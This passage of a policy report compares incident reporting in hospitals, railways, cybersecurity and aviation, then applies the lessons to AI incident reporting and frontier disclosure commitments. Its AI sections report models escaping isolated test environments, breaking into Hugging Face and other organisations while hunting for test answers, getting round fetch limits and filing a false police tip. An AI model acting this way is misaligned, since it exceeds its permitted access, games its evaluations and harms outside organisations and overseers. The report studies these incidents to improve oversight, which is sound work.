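| The event was not on the hospital's list of events to report | 8.5% |
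| The event was common in hospitals | 7.9% |
| Symptoms appeared after the patient went home | 5.1% |
| The patient had a history of similar events | 3.8% |
| No reason given | 2.4% |

Under every explanation except the one in the top row, staff probably did not think the event was reportable. Those explanations together account for 62% of all events, or about seven in ten unreported events. Many staff seem to have thought that incident reports were only for mistakes. Administrators at 34 hospitals said in interviews that they wanted staff to report any harm, but none of those hospitals had a list of events that staff must report.

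The hospitals did not list fear of punishment among their explanations. This is weak evidence that staff were unafraid, because the nurses and doctors involved did not answer for themselves, and managers may not notice or admit that their staff fear them. But fear is unlikely to explain why staff left out a common side effect that nobody would have blamed on them.

Fear could more easily explain why the events in the top row went unreported, although administrators suspected that staff were short of time or assumed a colleague would report them. If staff had reported all of those events, the capture rate would have risen from 14% to 38%. A promise of immunity that worked perfectly but did not change what staff thought they should report would still have left most of the harm unreported.

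### Whether hospitals have improved

The inspector general repeated the study with 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. Reviewers found 299 harmful events, and hospitals responded to questions about 266 of them. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, found that hospitals had missed about half, compared with 86% in the earlier study.

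Hospitals missed 49% of the events, and the inspector general could not tell whether they had captured another 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Hospitals had definitely captured only 94 of the 266 events, or 35%, so it would be wrong to conclude that the capture rate rose from 14% to 51%. So many cases may have been unclear because hospitals answered in 2023, about five years after the events.

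The two studies also counted different things. The earlier one covered incident reporting systems, including specialised ones such as infection logs, while the later one also counted "other surveillance systems". Hospitals most often found the 94 events by reviewing medical records (54%) or by monitoring patients in real time (40%). In the earlier study, 24 of the 40 reports began when a nurse noticed something during ordinary care. Hospitals may therefore have improved mainly by searching for harm, without staff becoming more willing to report it.

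Hospitals still disagreed with the reviewers about what counted as harm. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, and a smaller share were of a kind that the hospital did not usually record. In 2012 the inspector general had recommended a national list of reportable events, and the two responsible agencies had agreed. In 2025 the inspector general recommended that the agencies align definitions of harm, and its website still listed that recommendation as unimplemented in 2026.

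Legal duties did not solve this problem either. Hospitals had to report 15 of the 94 captured events to a state or to a federal infection-tracking system, but reported only five, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025). The office counted "don't know" answers as failures to report, so hospitals may have reported more than five. Confusion over the rules probably explains some of the omissions. One hospital did not report an infection because it thought the patient already had it on arrival, but reviewers found that the infection had developed more than three days after admission.

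### The railways' promise after East Palestine

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, began testing a Confidential Close Call Reporting System in 2007, inspired by the aviation scheme. Railway workers report mistakes, hazards and near misses to NASA, which acts as a neutral recipient. A team, usually of managers, workers and an FRA representative, then reviews the reports and recommends remedies.

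A railway that joins the close-call system promises not to discipline workers for the mistakes they report, a protection that the FAA's waiver does not give pilots. The railway also agrees not to revoke the certificate that a train driver or conductor needs to work. The protection does not apply if somebody was hurt, if hazardous material escaped, if the worker broke the rules wilfully, or if a manager or federal inspector saw the event as it happened.

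Because the employer has to make these promises, workers cannot use the system unless their railway joins. By August 2022, 23 of nearly 800 American railways had joined, according to GAO's *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022). The railways that had not joined employed about 77% of eligible workers.

In February 2023 a Norfolk Southern train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, releasing toxic gases and forcing everyone within a mile to leave home. The transportation secretary, Pete Buttigieg, asked the seven largest freight railways to join the close-call system. On 2 March their trade association, the Association of American Railroads, replied that all had agreed (Vantuono, *AAR*). A merger soon reduced their number to six.

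None of them has fully joined. Norfolk Southern started a pilot in 2024 for train drivers and conductors at three sites, and later added its dispatchers. BNSF Railway announced a one-year pilot for about 650 dispatchers. That pilot ended on 30 September 2025, after two extensions without a new agreement, according to the American Train Dispatchers Association's *C3RS pilot program to end at BNSF* (2025).

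In August 2026 the Federal Railroad Administration's *Participating Railroads* listed 21 participants, about as many as before the derailment. Norfolk Southern was the only large freight railway among them, and it was taking part on a pilot basis. The others were mostly passenger lines and small freight railways.

### The dispute over discipline

The large railways objected mainly to protecting workers who report a "known event", a rule violation that the employer has already discovered. Ian Jefferies, the head of their association, called this the crux of the dispute, according to Fortune's *Railroad giants slam the brakes on safety hotline* (2023). A worker who knows a manager has found the mistake could file a report just to escape punishment. Jefferies argued in Railway Age's *AAR* that repeated reports of this kind would turn a programme for preventing accidents into one for protecting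 jobs.

The unions replied that workers are afraid to use the railways' own hotlines. Vince Verna, a union representative who served on a federal working group about the scheme, said in CBS News' *Railroad companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment* that railway lobbyists called the scheme "get-out-of-jail-free". He called it a "don't-shoot-the-messenger program".

Both sides have a point. As with the pilots' waiver, protection matters most to the person reporting when the mistake is likely to come to light anyway, and the railways want to exclude those cases. But if protection covers them, a railway cannot punish a mistake it discovered by itself, although it may learn from the report why the mistake happened.

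The FAA limits how often a pilot can use its waiver, and a similar limit might have addressed the railways' complaint about "repeat offenders". The working group of railway, union and federal officials failed to agree on terms, and the FRA disbanded it in March 2025.

In April 2026 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) issued a rule that protects the certificates of drivers and conductors who report through the system. Railways previously needed a waiver from federal rules to offer this protection, but the FRA's *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers and Conductors* (2026) acknowledges that the agency had never refused one. The rule reduces paperwork, but it leaves participation voluntary and does not settle the argument that kept the large railways out.

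Most workers have no access to a protected scheme, which for them is a failure of design. Companies have an incentive to stay out, because the protection that encourages workers to report takes away a power that managers want to keep. Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific joined in the early years but soon left because they could not discipline workers, according to Trains' opinion article *Class I railroads must join confidential close call reporting system*.

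### What happened on the railways that joined

Accidents and incidents per million train miles fell by about 20% on participating railways after they joined, compared with 3% on other railways over the same period, according to an FRA analysis cited by CBS News. This is encouraging, but railways chose whether to join, and those that cared most about safety may have been the most likely to do so and might have improved anyway. Passenger lines also face different risks from freight railways, so the large freight companies might not see the same result.

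Workers can also lose trust in the scheme after their employer has joined. Unions at Amtrak, the national passenger railway, temporarily withdrew from the scheme during a contract dispute and after the company adopted a strict "zero-tolerance" safety policy. In April 2016, before the unions rejoined, an Amtrak train hit a backhoe at 99 miles per hour near Chester, Pennsylvania, killing two workers. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, found more than two dozen unsafe conditions, many involving rule violations. It said such a scheme could have prevented the accident, though nobody can know whether workers would have reported the conditions in time.

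### Legal protection for companies that share cyber threats

Unlike the railway and aviation schemes, which protect individuals, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies, so it is closer to what a maker of nanomaterials might have wanted. The law covers technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a server that hackers are using. If a company shares these signs in the approved way, the law shields it from lawsuits over the sharing, exempts the information from public disclosure, and limits regulators' power to use it against the company. The Department of Homeland Security set up a system, Automated Indicator Sharing, to pass these signs quickly between the government and other participants.

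Participation still fell in 2022 to its lowest level since 2017, and participants shared 93% fewer indicators that year than in 2020, according to a September 2024 report by the department's inspector general. The legal protection did not change over this period, so a loss of protection cannot explain the decline.

The 93% figure overstates how much companies lost interest, because a major federal contributor had stopped sharing over security concerns. Companies may also have moved to private sharing groups, which the law also protects. But the inspector general found that the agency running the system had no strategy for recruiting and keeping participants. Companies still had little reason to share, even though legal protection had removed one deterrent.

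The protection also lapsed when the law expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it in November, at first only until the end of January 2026. Companies' lawyers now have to consider whether the protection will last, much as railway workers wonder whether a one-year pilot will continue.

### Reports too thin to analyse

Even when staff report an event, the report may not explain why it happened. The HHS inspector general obtained complete forms for 19 of the 40 events that hospital staff had reported in the 2012 study. All 19 gave the date, place and type of event, but only ten covered contributing factors and only six covered whether the event was preventable. Several administrators said contributing factors were the most useful information because they could reveal, for example, that confusing labels had contributed to several different kinds of error.

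The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) found the same weakness at a large freight railway testing the close-call system at three terminals. Review teams often received too little detail to analyse an incident easily. Workers doubted that the scheme would keep their reports confidential and protect them from discipline. They also had reason to wonder whether it would last, because the railway had planned the pilot for only 12 months and had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year.

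The evaluation suggests that distrust may have made the reports less detailed, but it also describes poor training. The railway introduced the scheme over two days, between jobs, and anyone who was absent or joined the company later missed the introduction. Team members who knew the terminal well could sometimes work out the causes from a report with little detail. This was an advantage of having a separate team at each site, although the people involved did not think the railway could afford one everywhere.

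The homeland security inspector general found in 2020 that many indicators shared through the cyber system also lacked the background that participants needed to act on them. For example, the address of a suspicious server is of limited use to a company that does not know who is using the server or what kind of attack to expect.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

Hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 events that staff reported in the 2012 study, and five of the 40 led to a change in policy or practice. Administrators said that most of the others did not reveal a wider problem. Some may have been right, since some patients develop bedsores even with good care. In the later study, the inspector general had enough information to judge the response to 48 captured events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of them, and 11 led to improvements. The samples are too small to show whether hospitals became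 better at learning from reports.

Fixing a problem locally may not be enough if it also exists elsewhere. One of the railway review teams found that outdated terminology was causing a safety problem and corrected the terminology at its own terminal. When the researchers asked, the team agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but it had not recommended a wider change. Similarly, a United Airlines crew's 1974 warning about the approach to Dulles did not reach other airlines.

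The most serious recent case also happened near Washington. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport, and all 67 people on the two aircraft died. In March the NTSB published what earlier records showed about airliners and helicopters near the airport. Between October 2021 and December 2024:

- They came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times, or about 390 times a month.
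- In 85 cases, or about two a month, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

The larger number includes many encounters that controllers would have considered routine at an airport where helicopters regularly fly close to the runways, but the 85 are harder to dismiss. Records going back to 2011 also showed that, at least once a month, a helicopter came close enough to trigger an airliner's collision-avoidance system, which issues instructions to climb or descend.

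The FAA had access to these data before the accident, and Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said the agency could have used them at any time to see that there was a problem. The NTSB's final findings, in January 2026, blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route so close to a runway approach and for not regularly reviewing such routes and the available data. The board also criticised the agency for not acting on earlier recommendations to reduce the risk, and for relying too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other. The FAA evidently had the power to act, since it restricted helicopter flights near the airport within days of the collision.

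More reports would probably have made little difference here. The FAA already received pilots' voluntary reports, and tracking data showed encounters whether or not anyone reported them. But nobody regularly checked these records against the helicopter routes and then made sure that dangerous routes were changed.

### Which failures protection can cure

Protection can help most when people recognise an event but keep quiet because they fear the consequences. In the 2012 hospital study, the events most likely to fit this description are those that staff usually reported but this time did not. If protection had persuaded staff to report all of these, hospitals would have received about 112 reports instead of 40. At the same rate of follow-up, changes in policy or practice would have risen from five to 14.

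| | Actual result | If staff reported every type of event they usually report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful events | 293 | 293 |
| Reported | 40 | 112 |
| Led to a change | 5 | 14 |
| Changes as a share of harmful events | 2% | 5% |

This estimate is optimistic because some of those staff were probably busy rather than afraid, and a hospital with nearly three times as many reports might investigate a smaller share of them. The other unreported events need different remedies, such as a clear list of what to report or routine searches of medical records.

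Protection can also make reports more informative. A worker who trusts the scheme is more likely to admit being tired or having skipped a step, and may agree to answer an analyst's questions. Follow-up is easier in a confidential scheme than an anonymous one because the analyst knows whom to call. But a nurse who doesn't know why a drug label was confusing can't explain it, even if she feels safe reporting. Better forms, training and time to investigate would help more than protection in such cases.

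Giving reporters immunity does not make an organisation act on their warnings. Somebody also needs the job of looking for patterns across sites, the authority to order changes, and a deadline for explaining any decision not to act. In US aviation, for example, NASA can send an alert about a dangerous runway approach, but only the FAA can redesign it.

Acting on warnings may also bring in more reports. The railway evaluation found that workers come to trust a scheme when they see that colleagues who report are not disciplined and that their reports lead to visible improvements. If a railway promises immunity but doesn't fix the hazard, its workers have less reason to report again.

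## What this implies for voluntary AI incident reporting

Public databases of AI incidents rely mainly on the press, because the companies that know most about AI failures contribute little to them. The OECD's monitor searches news sites automatically. Wei and Heim (2025) point out in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society, and that such databases often lack the information developers would need to prevent a similar failure. A journalist can interview someone harmed by a chatbot's mistake but usually can't see the company's logs.

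In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of serious failures in their own tests, and other groups proposed new ways to report incidents.

### Why companies contribute so little

Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database hoping that companies and governments would build their own collections and share them. Eight years later, they have not done so. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) attributes the companies' inaction to fear of lawsuits, since a court could order a company to hand over an honest incident report to the people suing it.

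This fear has grown as American courts have begun to treat software as a product that can be defective. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits awaited the outcome.

Companies keep what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on flaws in their models. So much of the information already exists, unlike many of the toxicity studies that regulators wanted from nanomaterial companies. McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could make one company's products safer, but its competitors would learn nothing from those incidents.

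Companies may share some of this information privately. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. It was unclear how they were using the agreement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

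### FLARE-AI and reports from outside researchers

Independent researchers also find flaws in AI models, but Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) warned that these researchers lacked legal protection and a shared system for reporting flaws.

A trick that works on one company's AI model often works on others, but researchers have to report it to each company separately. Reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. They compared 12 reporting systems and found that these collected different information and used incompatible categories of harm. Some researchers gave up and posted their findings on social media.

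Their own system, FLARE-AI, lets a researcher write one report for every organisation concerned:

1. The researcher answers a few opening questions, which determine the rest of the form. Anyone reporting child sexual abuse material gets directions to the proper authorities, because even holding the material can be a crime.
2. The researcher fills in six compulsory fields and can complete up to 30 in all. The form shows only those that are relevant.
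3. FLARE-AI suggests developers, security bodies and incident databases that the flaw seems to concern, and the researcher chooses among them.
4. The researcher downloads the report in a format that other computer systems can read, and FLARE-AI sends it to the chosen organisations that accept direct delivery.

At its release on 1 July 2026, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. If it becomes fully operational, it will be a useful test of the design explanation, because it makes reporting easier without changing a researcher's legal position. A large rise in reports would suggest that the effort of reporting had been a major obstacle. But FLARE-AI cannot make a developer fix a flaw, and it does not cover failures that only the developer can see.

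### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations, asked for comments on a proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which companies would confidentially report their own security incidents and near misses involving AI. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped write the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), which cites NASA's aviation reporting scheme as a model.

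SAFE is meant for AI developers, companies that use their models, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and independent researchers. Government agencies could observe but not control it. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to report any AI system that broke into someone else's computers, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a real target after its operator suspected it had no permission. They would also have to report certain near misses and preserve evidence, such as the instructions given to the AI and a log of its actions.

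Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* and Cybersecurity Dive describe these deadlines:

| Deadline | What a member would do |
| --- | --- |
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a first confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report |
| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

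The 30-day deadline is subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints". Some delay is reasonable, since publishing details of an unfixed flaw could help attackers. But the legal exception could be very wide, because serious incidents are the most likely to lead to lawsuits.

SAFE also lacks two features that helped NASA's scheme. It offers companies no formal legal protection for what they report, and OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the best-known incidents of the summer, are not members of the alliance. An NVIDIA executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. Companies that had already joined were likely to be sympathetic, so this is weak evidence that others will take part.

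CircleID's *SAFE for Whom*, a commentary by a pilot, warns that SAFE's founding members come mostly from places close to the leading AI markets, and that their priorities could determine the incident categories before anyone else joins. In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented SAFE as a request for comments, so there was no uptake to measure.

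### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. The models got out of an environment that was meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for the answers to the test. The two companies' own statements give most of the timeline:

- **Late May:** An OpenAI team saw an AI agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access it was not supposed to have.
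- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert, but staff on duty decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- **5 July:** After an outage, OpenAI opened a security investigation. It made repairs and then resumed testing.
- **11 to 13 July:** The models broke into Hugging Face's servers and spread through its systems.
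- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that it had detected and stopped an intrusion by an autonomous AI system, and that it had told the police. It did not know whose model was responsible, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).
- **19 to 21 July:** A new alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected its models to the intrusion on 20 July, told Hugging Face, and announced its role the next day.

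OpenAI therefore went public within about a day of making the connection, but about eight weeks after its staff first saw signs of trouble. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. This resembles the hospital cases in which staff saw an event but did not realise it was one they should report.

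Hugging Face found the intrusion without OpenAI's help. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) also credited its own security team with discovering the activity. But in its later timeline, the company dated the alert that led to its discovery to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

Without OpenAI's admission, Hugging Face might never have learned who was responsible. Outsiders would have been even less likely to discover the warnings in May and June. OpenAI later found that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident.

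### Failures that Anthropic found in old records

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed three intrusions by its own models. The earliest happened in April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Anthropic found them by searching about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models might have had internet access.

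The search missed some relevant records, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. These records revealed a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed more closely. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

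The first search had therefore found three of the four incidents now known. Four incidents are too few to estimate a capture rate reliably, and Anthropic's larger search was not an independent check. But an outside organisation's request for records led the company to an incident it had missed. In an August letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress asked Anthropic whether it had learned of the earlier breaches only by reviewing its tests after OpenAI's disclosure.

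### The false police tip

On 9 October Anthropic described less serious cases in which Claude had acted on real websites in ways the company did not intend. Claude had run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, obtained restricted data, and got around limits on the web pages it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) called the impact minimal and did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The company had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

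On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form as if it might know something about a case. The police said they had the tip in their records, but the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them. They learned of it only when Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

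The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The notification came 81 days after the submission. How much of that time was a delay in reporting depends on when Anthropic noticed the tip.

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it or linked it to AI | When the public learned |
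| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face intrusion | July | Hugging Face found the intrusion; OpenAI identified its own models | 16 July, and 21 July for OpenAI's role |
| Anthropic's first three intrusions | From April | Anthropic | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth intrusion | January | Anthropic, while preparing records for METR | 9 September |
| False police tip | 18 July | Anthropic | 9 October |

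In every case, only the developer could reliably say that its model was responsible. Other incidents may have stayed secret. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed. Meta also disclosed an intrusion in the summer. Other developers may have been silent because they had no incidents, did not look for any, or decided not to publish them.

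### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws requiring frontier developers to report some incidents.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What companies must report | Deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, plus some dangerous deception by a model | Safety incidents, in terms close to California's | "Serious incidents" involving the most capable general-purpose models |
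| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay; a code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A state office for AI oversight | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 |

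California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The state's AI law excludes the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running in July. Companies report to the state, not to the public, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The state's emergency office is due to produce its first annual summary, without company names, in 2027.

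At a hearing on 10 August, an official from that office said the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. A lack of reports would not show whether companies were complying, because they may have had no incidents serious enough to require a report.

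OpenAI notified European authorities about the intrusion, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the research group GovAI. But European rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with each other.

OpenAI has since asked California to widen its law to cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The change would probably have covered the Hugging Face intrusion but not the false police tip, which exposed nobody's information.

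Deadlines may matter less than they seem to, because they usually run from the date of discovery. If California's 15-day limit had applied to the events at OpenAI, and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, it would have met the deadline with two weeks to spare. If what its staff saw in late May counted as discovery, the report would have been due around mid-June, a month before the intrusion. A company that never searches its records may discover nothing, in which case the reporting period never begins.

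### How well the three explanations fit

Companies have less to lose by reporting an incident that may come out anyway, so the disclosures OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026 don't necessarily contradict the view that companies lose by reporting. Both published damaging information that no American law required them to release. But OpenAI did so after Hugging Face had announced the attack and called in the police, and the victims of the three intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July could also have gone public.

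Jung and Kwon's model predicts that bad news from another source can also lead silent companies to disclose, because outsiders begin to think worse of companies that stay silent. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their intrusions within days of OpenAI's announcement. This fits the model, although the announcement may instead have prompted them to check their own tests.

Some disclosures are harder to explain this way. The day before OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, it disclosed that another unreleased model had got out of its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. In September it disclosed six more incidents, along with a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Companies may gain trust by being open, or may hope to influence the rules that lawmakers are writing.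 The incentive view still explains why they have not regularly reported ordinary failures to a shared database, where lawyers could search for them.

The design of a reporting scheme matters most for people outside the companies. A researcher who finds a flaw may not know where to report it, and an easier form could solve that problem. Company staff already know how to reach a regulator, so better design would help them mainly by clarifying which events count as incidents, as OpenAI's missed warnings suggest.

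Data was missing for a different reason here than with nanomaterials. Anthropic had evidence of the January intrusion for months, but nobody had found it among millions of records. Finding such evidence takes computing power and staff time, but no new scientific method. A regulator could therefore ask companies to keep their records and search them regularly. Understanding the causes of incidents is harder, and Wei and Heim note that AI incident investigation is still immature.

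### Combining compulsory and voluntary reports

Many researchers favour a combined system, in which companies must report serious incidents and people can report near misses voluntarily with some protection. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes a version of this based on reporting in other sectors.

Wei and Heim's comparison of reporting in nine American industries, published at the AAAI conference in 2026, helps explain why one scheme may not be enough. The industries were nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, railways, workplace safety and healthcare. Eight of the nine used other reporting systems in addition to independent databases.

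Wei and Heim found that a scheme can aim to help people learn from failures or to hold someone accountable, but few do both because the two aims call for different designs. People are more candid with a neutral recipient, but a regulator needs names and evidence to punish negligence. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that governments may need several schemes with different purposes.

Separate schemes can also reach people who know different things. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. Pesticide reports come from farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and many others, because the harm can appear far from where someone used the product. Similarly, the developer of an AI model may know how it failed, while a company using the model or a member of the public knows what harm it did.

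Voluntary reporting can capture a very high share of incidents. The FAA does not require airlines to report collisions with birds and other wildlife, but a study estimated that its reporting systems received 91% of those involving commercial aircraft. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. However, a bird strike often leaves visible evidence and is rarely anyone's fault, whereas a company whose AI model breaks into a stranger's server may be blamed for it, and the break-in may be harder for others to notice.

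Evidence from other industries supports a legal duty to report serious incidents, because those are the ones companies have the most to lose by reporting. This duty would also be easier to enforce on frontier developers than on nanomaterial makers. There are few frontier developers, so a regulator can name them, as the American road safety regulator did with makers of automated vehicles, and ask any that have not reported to explain why.

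People disagree more about near misses. GovAI's brief recommends making companies report them, including those during training, testing and internal use, and trying out legal protection for companies that come forward early. The Hugging Face case is a strong argument for this, because the events of May and June might have alerted a regulator weeks before the intrusion. But a duty to report would have worked only if OpenAI's staff had recognised those events as near misses. The staff on duty had decided that the June alert did not justify stopping the test.

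A sensible compromise would be to require companies to report a short list of easily recognised near misses, such as an AI system gaining internet access during a test meant to run without it. Employees and outside researchers could report anything else to a neutral recipient. The law would need to protect employees from their employers as well as from the regulator, since they could lose their jobs for reporting on a company's model.

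### Unclear definitions

Even a short list could produce too many reports or too few. In Anthropic's largest search, 9.2 million records showed signs of internet access, but only four contained intrusions of the kind the company was looking for. Many of the others were presumably harmless. If companies had to report every sign of internet access, a regulator could not read all the reports. California's threshold, on the other hand, excluded all four intrusions.

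Lawmakers have not agreed on the basic terms either. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define words such as "hazard", "accident", "vulnerability" and "safety incident", and create a path to federal reporting that starts with voluntary schemes. McGregor expects a difficult political fight over the thresholds. He recommends beginning with security incidents, because governments already know how to collect reports of software vulnerabilities and companies object less to sharing them.

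This would probably bring in reports sooner, but it would leave out many harms that worry the public, such as a chatbot giving bad advice to a suicidal teenager. Wei and Heim do the opposite and exclude security incidents from their study. The events of July are hard to place in either category, because a failure to control an AI model led to a security breach at Hugging Face.

SAFE's draft usefully clarifies that a company would have to report an incident even if the AI system mistook a real environment for a simulation. This matters because Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected them to real systems.

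### Liability

Legal protection could encourage companies to report, but it could also leave victims worse off. If OpenAI could not be sued over anything it reported, Hugging Face might have no way to recover the cost of the intrusion.

A narrower rule could give companies the same use immunity that pilots have, which would bar only the report itself as evidence. Victims with their own evidence would lose little, but Hugging Face's evidence did not show whose model had attacked it. In such cases, the law could protect only the company's analysis of the causes and require the company to tell victims that it was responsible.

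Even legal protection may not bring in many reports. American companies already have it when they share signs of cyber attacks, yet participation in the government's sharing system fell. A temporary trial, as GovAI suggests, would show whether companies reported more.

### Few independent observers

A regulator needs a way to find incidents that companies did not report. Aviation regulators can use radar and flight recorders, but most evidence of an AI system's behaviour during tests is on the developer's own computers.

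OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate its models' behaviour in the Hugging Face case. But it limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although its staff had seen warning signs in May. The two organisations also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company had responded, according to Mission Local. Their report could therefore add to what outsiders knew about the models, but it could not test OpenAI's account of its own decisions.

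Some checks don't require the developer's permission. Organisations that suffer an intrusion can report it themselves, and government evaluators can disclose what happens in their own tests, as Britain's AI Security Institute did after an incident with an Anthropic model. A regulator could compare these reports with those from developers. The comparison would miss incidents that victims never noticed, such as the tip in the Philadelphia police's spam folder.

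GovAI recommends requiring independent investigations of the most serious events, telling developers which records to keep, and making it easier to trace an AI agent to the company running it. With these measures in place, an auditor could search a random sample of a developer's test records and count how many of the incidents it found had also been reported. Nobody has done this for a frontier developer, so the share of AI incidents that get reported, under voluntary or compulsory schemes, is unknown.

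## What this implies for frontier AI companies' disclosure commitments

Frontier AI companies have also promised to publish safety information before anything goes wrong. These promises are easier to check than incident reporting, because anyone can see whether a promised document exists. It is harder to judge whether the document contains enough information to assess a risk. In 2026, outside evaluators who had seen confidential evidence began to publish their judgments on this.

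### What companies promised and who delivered

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September and Apple signed in July 2024, for a total of 16. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it. One of the eight commitments was to publish reports on their models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests.

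The White House set no deadline and assigned no one to monitor the commitments, so there is no official count of which companies kept them. It was also unclear which models the commitments covered. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any company had yet released, so a company that stayed slightly behind its rivals would have promised nothing. The September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

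Sixteen companies, including many of the same ones, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit co-hosted by Britain and South Korea in May 2024. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Mistral, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining how it would measure severe risks and what it would do if a model became too dangerous. More companies had joined by 7 February, bringing the total to 20, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

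In March 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, counted 12 companies with published frameworks, or 60% of the signatories. IBM, Mistral and Samsung were not among the 12, and xAI had published only a draft. METR's December 2025 update also covered 12 companies.

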